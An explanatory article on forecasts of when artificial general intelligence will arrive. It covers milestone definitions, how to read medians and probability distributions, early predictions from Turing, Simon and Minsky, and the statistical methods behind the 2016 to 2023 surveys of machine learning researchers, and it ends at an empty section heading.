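# Ten-year and forty-year AGI timelines: how forecasts of advanced AI changed and why

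## What an AGI timeline says and how to read one

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is AI that matches or beats people at most or all cognitive work. Between 2016 and 2022, large surveys of AI researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within about forty years. Many forecasters now say ten years or less, and some say much less. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows the work. Others still expect AGI to take decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast from a standing panel of experts was 2050.

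This spread exists partly because people disagree about AI, and partly because they forecast different events under similar names or quote different points of similar forecasts.

### Four milestones and one surgeon

There is no agreed test for AGI, so each forecaster has to pick an existing definition or write a new one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, collects eight definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote a strict one, which defines AGI as a system on the market that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

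The researcher surveys use two other milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) says high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives once machines working without human help can do every task better than people can, and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when the same holds for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. HLMI used to mean a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical human. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) extended the requirement to every task, and noted that surveys using the older, easier definition should produce earlier dates, other things being equal.

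Transformative AI is a different kind of milestone, defined by AI's effect on the world. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky meant the term to be looser than AGI, in that AI could qualify by greatly speeding up a few sciences even if it lacked many human abilities. In other respects the definition is very demanding. Open Philanthropy later found that most newcomers misread it, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "4th industrial revolution".

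A surgeon's job shows how the milestones can arrive in different years. Suppose, with invented dates, that in 2031 an AI reads scans, chooses operations and plans them better than nearly all surgeons, and does equally well at the desk work in every other occupation. That is AGI on a definition limited to non-physical work, though humans still perform the surgery. By 2034 such systems have sped up science so much that the economy is changing as it did in the industrial revolution, so AI is now transformative, even though surgery still requires a human. In 2042 robots can cut, suture and deal with sudden bleeding better and more cheaply than a person, and machines can also do the last hard tasks in other occupations, so HLMI has arrived. A forecaster who thinks that combining all those tasks into a working surgeon is a further problem might put FAOL at 2050.

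In 2023 the researchers' median dates for HLMI and FAOL were about seventy years apart, a gap that is hard to justify from the definitions. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so HLMI should bring about FAOL or come very close to it. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much.

Even within one kind of milestone, a small change in the threshold can move the forecast date by decades. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences when AI would be able to automate different shares of the tasks humans are paid to do. In the median forecasts, AI had a 50% chance of being able to automate 90% of these tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50 years.

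### Being able to do the work and doing it

The surgeon's dates are all forecasts of when the technology will be feasible, not of when a patient should expect a robot. The survey wording for HLMI and FAOL includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". For single tasks, Grace and colleagues counted something as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build it in under a year if it chose to. Once a surgical robot is feasible, a hospital still has to buy it, a regulator has to license it and an insurer has to cover it.

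Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. First, the capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. Then people put it into widely used products, and finally it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. The delays between stages can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, so electricity may be a poor guide. Some forecasts that seem to conflict are about different stages, so a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment before 2045 can both be right.

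Karnofsky defines transformative AI partly by its effects and partly by its capabilities. His rough definition requires the transition itself to happen. His more detailed one also counts AI that could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, at about the cost of hiring people, even if it isn't yet doing them. Two forecasts of "transformative AI" may therefore differ by years even if the forecasters agree on every technical question.

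People also use "timelines" to mean the time until other events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several, including the time until humans are effectively out of the loop in AI research and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Anyone comparing two dates has to check which event each one refers to.

### A probability for every year

Once the event is defined, a full timeline is a probability distribution. It assigns some chance to the event happening in 2027, some to 2028, and so on, and perhaps some to it never happening. People usually quote only one number from this distribution, and the common choices mean quite different things.

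The median year is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The most likely year, or mode, is the single year with the highest chance, which may still be small. The "10% by" year is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 10% chance of having happened. It matters most to people who must prepare for the event even though they do not expect it soon. In 2016 Karnofsky argued for making AI risk a priority because he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years, and he made no claim about the median.

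The LessWrong post *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* explains that the expected arrival time is undefined for anyone who gives some chance to AGI never arriving. Such a person can only average over the cases in which it does arrive, which limits how useful the average is.

A median leaves out much of a forecast, including the chance that AGI arrives in any given year. If AGI has the same chance *p* of arriving each year, given that it has not come yet, the chance that it arrives within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*. A median of forty years then corresponds to a yearly chance of about 1.7%, and a median of ten years to about 6.7%.

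| Chance of AGI within | Forty-year median | Ten-year median |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8% | 29% |
| 10 years | 16% | 50% |
| 20 years | 29% | 75% |
| 40 years | 50% | 94% |
| 80 years | 75% | over 99% |

Someone with a forty-year median thus already accepts about a 16% chance of AGI within ten years, close to the chance of rolling a six with one die. If AGI arrived in year nine, this person would be surprised, but the forecast would not be proved unreasonable. The ten-year forecaster still gives a 6% chance that AGI will not have arrived after forty years. The forty-year forecaster reaches a 10% chance of AGI after about six years, and the ten-year forecaster reaches it after about eighteen months. The two forecasts would look identical in a headline that gave only the most likely year. That year is the next one for both forecasters, since AGI can arrive in a later year only if it has not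 arrived in any year before.

### Why the shape matters

In real forecasts, the yearly chance of AGI changes over time. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model estimated the computing needed for transformative AI by comparing it with what nature needed to produce intelligence. In the summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the model had a median of 2052 and gave an 8% chance by 2030 and 78% by 2100. A constant yearly chance with the same median would give a similar figure for 2100, roughly 82%, but more than twice the chance by 2030, roughly 20%.

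The reason lies in how such models reach a date, which takes two terms to explain. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP a developer uses to train a model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers until it does its task well. (A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.) The largest known training run in Epoch AI's records as of July 2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If everyone alive did one calculation a second, they would need about two billion years to match it. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

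Now suppose that AGI needs some fixed but unknown amount of training compute. The yearly chance of reaching AGI is close to zero while the largest training runs are far too small, and it rises as they grow into the range that the forecaster finds plausible. At fivefold growth a year, a thousandfold increase takes a little over four years, so developers could get through much of that range quickly. If money, chips or electricity then run short, growth slows, developers get through less of the range each year, and the yearly chance drops again. A forecaster who reasons this way ends up with a probability distribution that has a hump followed by a long tail of later years.

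Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for short timelines, has published forecasts of about this shape. Ord (2026) discusses one from early 2026 in *Broad Timelines*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of such AI by then. The median was 2030. The middle 80% range ran from 2027 to some year after 2050, with a 10% chance of a still later date. Ord's own forecast, for a somewhat different milestone, has a median of 2038 and an 80% range of three to 100 years.

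Kokotajlo's median at the time was four years, but most people told "four years" would have taken it to mean between three and five. Ord complains that people treat a named year as the point after which they can object that nothing has happened. This seems right, but medians are still useful because they are the easiest number to compare across forecasters and over time, as long as they are compared with other medians.

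Newspapers have confused the most likely year with the median. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how superhuman AI might arrive in *AI 2027*, their most likely year was 2027 and their medians were somewhat later. In January 2026, several papers reported that the group had pushed its forecast back. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the Guardian, among others, had compared the old most likely year with a new median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had slipped from 2028 to the end of 2030, so counting from 2027 would overstate the delay by a year.

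The expert panel's 2050 needs similar care because it is a conditional median. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and 2050 is the midpoint of only the cases in which that happens. The overall chance reaches 50% at the year by which AGI has arrived in 62.5% of those cases, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The panel's figures for the same cases were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. This estimate is rough because it treats the median answers of many people as one person's forecast, but quoting 2050 without its condition makes the panel's forecast seem about seven years earlier than it was.

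### Dates and distances

Forecasters also switch between giving a date ("2060") and a number of years ("forty years"). Someone who said "forty years" in both 2000 and 2020 moved the predicted date from 2040 to 2060, while someone who said "2060" both times kept the same date as the remaining time fell from sixty years to forty.

Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported that the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey. The forecast wait fell by eight years, from 45 to 37, but six of those years had passed between the surveys, and the predicted date moved only two years earlier.

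Whether the predicted date or the number of years remaining should stay fixed from one forecast to the next depends on what the forecaster believes about progress. If AGI requires a lucky idea that is equally likely to turn up in any year, then a year without it is no reason to change the estimate, and next year's forecast should again be "forty years". If AGI instead requires reaching a measurable threshold, such as a given amount of training compute, then after a year of progress at the expected pace, the date should stay the same and the number of years remaining should fall by one. A forecaster who holds this second view but keeps saying "forty years" is implying that progress keeps falling short of what they expected.

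## Predictions from 1950 to 2013

The best-known early forecast was for something much easier than AGI. Turing (1950) described an "imitation game" in which an interrogator questions a person and a computer without seeing them and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years a computer could play well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. A program could do this without being able to do anybody's job. Turing also hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, but he gave no date for this.

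No such program had appeared by 2000. In 2009, participants at a conference on AGI estimated a 50% chance that AI would pass a Turing test by 2040, according to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016).

### Sixty programmers for fifty years

Turing supported the forecast with a small calculation. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing favored the low end, supposed that most of the storage held visual memories, and guessed that 10^9 digits would be enough to play the game. A store of 10^7 digits was already practical in 1950. Speed seemed no obstacle, since electronic parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

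The program still had to be written. Turing could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate every day for fifty years would produce 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 digits, or about 1.1 × 10^9. This would just fill the store if they discarded nothing.

Turing assumed the fifty years in this calculation, so it can't support the date. The calculation also measures only the length of the program, not how hard it would be to work out what to write. Turing knew a faster method was desirable, and suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it.

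### Simon, Minsky and Good

Later forecasters made bolder predictions, though not always as bold as people remember. Muehlhauser checked the original texts in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), written for Open Philanthropy. In one of the most quoted, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years of doing "any work that a man can do". People often date this sentence to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960.

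In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. This reading seems too generous, because comparative advantage determines who does a job that both people and machines could do. Simon could consistently have believed that machines would be able to do everything. His forecast lacks only the later HLMI requirement that machines also do everything more cheaply. The forecast failed on either reading. Daniel Crevier, a historian of AI whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote that at the end of the 1970s the intelligent machine seemed no closer than it had a decade earlier. Simon had also said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for a computer to beat the reigning champion in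 a match.

The most extreme quotation of the period may not be genuine. *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article in *Life* magazine (Darrach, 1970), quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. According to the article, other researchers thought this too optimistic and predicted fifteen. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. There is reason to doubt the article, which calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and suggests that the robot Shakey, suitably equipped, could explore the moon alone for months, when according to Crevier it could barely get down a straight corridor.

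Minsky later recalled agreeing with the computer scientist John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing this range before 1981, and in 1967 Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That deadline is vague, but on any ordinary reading it had passed by 2000.

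The mathematician I. J. Good gave several forecasts, and his dates moved later. In 1962 he guessed that machines would be taking over the hardest problems in science by 1978. By 1970 he was guessing that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would arrive in about 1994, give or take ten years. The new date was sixteen years later than the first, and the expected wait had grown from sixteen years to twenty-four.

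### The 1972 poll

People who publish forecasts are not a random sample of researchers. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Muehlhauser suspects that many early AI scientists shared such doubts but had less reason to write about them.

The one poll from the period, which Michie (1973) reported in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, supports this. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field were asked how long it would be before computers showed intelligence at the adult human level. According to *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post about past forecasts, nobody chose five years, one person chose ten, 16 chose twenty, 20 chose fifty, and 26 chose more than fifty.

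The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. Grace (2015) notes in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost every later poll had produced a shorter estimate. The poll seems to have offered only five possible answers, so some people who would have said thirty-five years may have chosen fifty.

Seventeen of the 63 respondents had been proved wrong by 1992. If AGI arrives in the late 2020s, as the shortest current forecasts predict, the median respondent will have been less than ten years too early. A single coarse question can't show that the group had any forecasting skill. But the answers count against the common claim that AI researchers have always said "twenty years", because the collection Grace checked contains only eleven other predictions from before 1980.

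### Reading a date off the price of computing

After 1970, published forecasts of human-level AI became rare. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in a narrow job such as configuring computer orders. The collection Muehlhauser examined has only three individual forecasts from between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extended the trend in computer power until it matched an estimate of the brain's.

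Some invented round numbers illustrate the method. Suppose the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, $1,000 buys a computer that performs 10^9, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every eighteen months. A $1,000 computer would have to become a million times faster to match the brain, which takes about twenty doublings, or thirty years. A forecaster who did this calculation in 1990 would have predicted 2020.

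Even large errors in the estimate for the brain change the predicted date surprisingly little. If the brain performs a thousand times more operations than assumed, computers need ten more doublings to match it, which delays the date by only fifteen years. The budget matters about as much. A laboratory willing to spend $10 million instead of $1,000 would have a big enough machine twenty years sooner. Forecasters who disagree widely about the brain can therefore predict similar dates, which makes the method look more reliable than it is.

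The main weakness of forecasts based on computing power is their assumption that a computer as powerful as a brain will soon be as intelligent as one. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, object that this follows only if AI needs no new insights, which forecasters often don't try to show. They distinguish progress that comes from steady work and money, which people predict fairly well, from progress that depends on an unexpected idea. Turing, unlike these forecasters, thought computers were already fast enough and lacked only the program and some storage. In 1961 Minsky doubted, but did not rule out, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. The Samsung Galaxy S6, a phone released in 2015, is 2.9 million times faster than an IBM 704, but its release did not lead to human-level AI.

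The futurist Ray Kurzweil used Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, as one input to a much broader theory of accelerating evolution and technology. He predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a date near 2028 for human-level AI. Neither year has come yet, and both are close to the dates that forecasters with short timelines now give for AGI. These forecasts look much better than Simon's or Minsky's, although an accurate date would not show that the reasoning behind it was sound. Cotra's biological anchors model later extended this use of hardware trends by also trying to estimate the computing needed to train an AI.

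### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Ninety-five of them gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the year by which the forecaster gave a 50% chance of AI, if there was one, and the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. If someone had predicted only weaker AI or superintelligence, Armstrong used that date without adjusting it, so the dates are not all for the same event.

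The predictions varied widely, often by fifty years. The most common range was 16 to 25 years from the date of the prediction, given in 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts' predictions were no different from anyone else's. One popular explanation for the clustering was that a date about twenty years away is close enough to make a researcher's work sound important, but too distant for a failed prediction to embarrass them during their career.

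Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", meaning unexplained expert judgment. An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

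| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

These percentages are rough because there are so few predictions. Armstrong still sees a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", but such predictions are twice as common among AGI researchers as among other AI researchers. The difference may reflect who chooses to work on AGI rather than a bias in how people pick dates, because someone who expects AGI in twenty years has more reason to work on it than someone who expects it in two hundred.

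Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 individual forecasts in a cleaned version of the sample came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and a single series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the sample had ties to the futurist circle, and might have found quite different forecasts if they had known more machine learning researchers.

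### Do people predict AGI just before they die?

Another theory is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala tested it by comparing the predicted date of AI with the forecaster's expected year of death, using the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan. For example, a forecaster expected to die in 2050 would fit the law closely by predicting AI between 2045 and 2055.

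Only twelve of the 55 predictions, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. That is barely more than chance, since a ten-year window would contain about a sixth of dates spread evenly over sixty years. The preference for twenty-year waits would also produce a few matches. A sixty-year-old who expects to live to eighty and says "twenty years" fits the law, whatever the reason for saying it. The Maes-Garreau law therefore does not hold up as a rule about forecasters, though some individuals may well have hoped that AI would save them.

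### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

Surveys don't rely on whoever chooses to publish a prediction, but their results depend heavily on who is surveyed. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field, 41% of those voting thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen. Three years later, 21 people at an AGI conference gave a median estimate of 2045 for AI that could do Nobel-quality research.

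In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom tried to reach a wider range of people by sending one questionnaire to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two AGI conferences, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most-cited living authors in AI. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), assuming that science continued without major disruption. The survey used the older, less demanding definition of HLMI, under which a machine had to be able to do only most human professions.

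| Group | Replies | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median was as early as 2040 largely because 72 of the 170 replies came from the AGI conferences. In the other three groups the median was 2048 or 2050, which is why Müller and Bostrom summarize the result as 2040 to 2050. They left out anyone who answered "never", which was seven people for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date. Counting those 28 would probably push the median 90% date past 2075.

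The people who refused to answer are harder to account for. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got answers from three. Two of the three were from the most-cited group, and both expected HLMI earlier than that group's median. These three replies are very weak evidence of what people like Dreyfus, who presumably remained silent, would have answered.

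Müller and Bostrom warned that forecasts tend to place advanced AI about 25 years in the future, regardless of when they are made. The overall median in their own survey was about 27 years ahead.

### What the failures say about later forecasts

Simon's and Minsky's failed predictions are weak evidence about when AGI will come, though people often cite them to dismiss short timelines. Such early predictions would have failed whether AGI was due in 2030 or 2130. They are better evidence about how reliable intuition is as a method of forecasting AGI. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and people who forecast AGI from intuition have neither advantage. Armstrong and Sotala conclude that forecasters should be much less certain of any date, which means taking both earlier and later arrivals more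 seriously.

Some of the early overconfidence was avoidable. In 1965, Dreyfus published a detailed critique of AI's methods that examined what the programs of the day could and could not do. Muehlhauser read it fifty years later and found it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He guesses that if he had spent more than forty hours in the 1960s trying to estimate the pace of progress, he would have sided with the skeptics, though he can't be sure in hindsight. Newer forecasts of short timelines need the same examination of what current programs can do. Forecasters can also make predictions for the next year or two, as some now do, so that they learn of their mistakes before their main forecast comes due.

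## The researcher surveys of 2016 to 2022 and the forty-year answer

The groups Müller and Bostrom surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave median dates between 2040 and 2050 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In 2016, a larger sample of machine learning researchers gave a date near 2060, and new samples in 2019 and 2022 gave almost the same date. The forty-year figure comes from the last three surveys.

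Katja Grace, who led the 2016 and 2022 surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *some survey results* that the later date surprised her after several years of progress in machine learning, but that the stricter definition of HLMI made it less surprising.

### Three samples, about one date

In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 352 replied. On average, they gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years.

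*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a late-2019 survey of authors from the same two conferences, using a definition that was easier to meet. Machines only had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, and did not have to do them more cheaply. The survey put the chance of this at 50% by 2060. Of the 524 people who replied, 214 skipped the forecasting questions, so only 11% of those contacted gave a usable forecast.

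AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (Grace and others, 2022) used the 2016 definition again. The survey was sent to a random half of the researchers who had published at the 2021 conferences, and respondents put the 50% date 36.6 years away.

| Survey | Contacted | Replied | Answers on HLMI | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | 259 | 2025 | 2061 |
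| 2019 | 2,652 | 524 (20%) | 289 | 2034 | 2060 |
| 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 (17%) | 461 | 2029 | 2059 or 2060 |

Respondents in 2016 and 2022 had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Their dates therefore leave out the chance that a war or other catastrophe delays HLMI, so an unconditional forecast from the same people should be somewhat later.

### From three answers to one curve

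Respondents to these surveys gave years paired with probabilities of HLMI, not just a single year. In the AI Impacts (2022) survey, half the respondents said how many years it would take to reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI. The other half said how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. An answer of "30 years" can't be averaged directly with "22% within 40 years", so the researchers first turned each person's three answers into a curve that gives a probability for every year.

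They used gamma distributions, which have two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. The chance of arrival around year *t* is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) · e^(−*t*/*θ*). If the shape is 1, the chance of HLMI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, is constant. With a larger shape, that chance starts low and rises, and with a smaller one, it starts high and falls. For each person, they chose the shape and scale that minimized the sum of the squared differences in probability between the curve and the three answers.

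Suppose a respondent answers 5 years for 10%, 30 years for 50% and 100 years for 90%. A gamma curve with a shape of 1 and a scale of 43.3 years fits these answers closely, giving 10.9%, 50.0% and 90.1% at those points. This curve is equivalent to a constant chance of about 2.3% a year. It also gives probabilities that the respondent never stated, which are 21% within 10 years, 37% within 20 and 60% within 40.

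To combine the curves, we first add two more invented respondents, an optimist with a median of 10 years and a skeptic with a median of 200 years, whose curves have the same shape.

| Chance within | Optimist | First respondent | Skeptic | Average | Middle value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 50% | 21% | 3% | 25% | 21% |
| 30 years | 88% | 50% | 10% | 49% | 50% |
| 100 years | over 99% | 90% | 29% | 73% | 90% |

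Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probabilities for each year and reported the year in which the average reached 50%, here about 31 years away. If they had averaged the respondents' years instead, a few very distant dates would have made the result much later. Among 27 people from the 2016 survey whose answers Zhang and colleagues list separately, the mean wait for a 50% chance was 453 years and the median was 47.

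The average curve is flatter than the first respondent's because the optimist raises the chance within ten years and the skeptic lowers the chance within a century. A published 10% date can therefore depend heavily on a minority who expect HLMI soon, even when most respondents consider it very unlikely by that date.

### Several dates for the same survey

Sources give three different dates for the 2016 survey. The method just described gives 2061. Zhang and colleagues got 2058 from the same answers by taking the median shape and median scale of the respondents' curves, then drawing one curve from those two numbers. They preferred this method because extreme answers affect it less and there is some evidence that it produces more accurate forecasts. It also produces a steeper curve, so it changes the early dates more than it changes the median. The 10% date for the 2016 survey moves from 2025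 to 2032.

The remaining date, 2057, was calculated without curves, as the median answer among people who were asked for years. Earlier surveys had also asked for years, so 2057 is the fairest number to compare with Müller and Bostrom's. Grace and colleagues compared it with a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh that used an almost identical definition and found medians of 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists.

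For 2022 the discrepancy is only a year. AI Impacts rounded 36.6 years to 37 and printed 2059, while Grace and colleagues give 2060 in their later paper. Rounding or a slight change in how they cleaned the data could explain this.

These differences are small, but so are the changes between surveys. A reader who compares 2061 with 2059 will conclude that researchers' forecast moved earlier after 2016, and one who compares 2058 with 2060 will conclude that it moved later.

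### Asking for years or for probabilities

The question format affects the forecast far more than the choice of curve does. In the 2022 survey, Grace found that the 50% date was 29 years away among people who gave years and 46 years away among people who gave probabilities. The published figure of 37 years describes neither group well.

People were assigned to a format at random, so a difference of opinion between the groups can't easily explain the gap, which also appeared in 2016 and 2019. Zhang and colleagues report that asking for years made forecasts 57% shorter in 2019, but they seem to have misread their regression. It predicted the logarithm of the wait, so a coefficient of −0.57 means forecasts were about 43% shorter, which is still a large effect for a change in format that should make no difference.

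The raw answers of the 49 people who took part in both 2016 and 2019 show how the inconsistency arises. In 2016, those who gave years had median answers of 17 years for a 10% chance and 47 years for a 50% chance, which implies roughly a 40% chance within 40 years. Those who gave probabilities had a median answer of a 22% chance within 40 years.

This is only a guess, but people asked for a probability may start from zero and move up cautiously, while those asked for the year of a 50% chance have to accept that HLMI will probably come and then pick a date. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which format gives better forecasts, so they gave the two equal weight. That is reasonable when there is no evidence for either, but it means the "forty years" figure depends partly on how many people got each question.

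### Every task or every occupation

Some respondents answered a question about full automation of labor (FAOL) instead of HLMI. In 2016 they put a 50% chance of FAOL 122 years away, while those asked about HLMI put a 50% chance of HLMI 45 years away. In 2022 the dates were 2164 for FAOL and 2060 for HLMI.

By their definitions, HLMI and FAOL should arrive at about the same time, with FAOL if anything slightly earlier, because HLMI also covers tasks that belong to no occupation. The 2016 answers about single jobs are just as hard to reconcile with the HLMI date. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI in 30 years but machines that could do an AI researcher's job only in 109, even though a machine that does every task better than people can already do that job.

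Grace and colleagues mention two differences between the questions that might help explain the gap of 77 years or more. Only the HLMI question included the assumption of no major disruption, but this doesn't seem enough to explain the gap unless respondents thought a catastrophe very likely. Also, before answering the FAOL question, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

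This second difference is the more plausible explanation, but it doesn't settle which date to believe. Thinking about a particular surgeon or researcher may remind people of real difficulties they overlook when asked about "every task", in which case the later date deserves more weight. It may also lead them to treat the hardest job they can imagine as a separate problem, even though a machine that could do all the other jobs would probably be close to doing that one too. Nobody has tested these explanations, for example by asking about the four jobs before the HLMI question.

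### A reanalysis of the method

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines how much each of these choices affects the result. It uses the answers to the larger 2023 survey, but the method was the same as in 2016 and 2022.

One of Adamczewski's complaints is that a gamma curve, with only two adjustable numbers, can't generally pass through three points. In one case a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in five thousand. Minimizing squared differences allows this because it treats a gap between 90% and 99.98% as no worse than a gap between 50% and 60%. He replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match all three answers exactly. The combined forecast hardly changed, so the poor fits are not a good reason to distrust the published dates.

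His other changes had larger effects. He used the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year instead of the mean, and he pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight because he considered them two wordings of one question.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
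| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Pooling accounts for most of the change in the 50% date from 24 years after the survey to 50. Using the middle value instead of the average narrows the range because extreme respondents, like the optimist and the skeptic in the table of three invented respondents, no longer pull the ends of the curve apart. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement and has very little confidence that the middle value is better than the average.

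He also checked which of the two dates other writers use. Of twenty articles citing the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The forty-year figure is also based on the HLMI answers alone. When AI Impacts published the 2022 result, it warned that the date would be earlier than an overall estimate because it left out the FAOL answers. The two dates were a century apart, so pooling the answers would presumably have produced a figure well above forty years.

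The year 2073 falls between the very different answers that different groups gave, so I would not treat it as the true opinion of AI researchers either.

 The pooled number is useful mainly as a check on how much the choice of question matters.

### The people who answered twice

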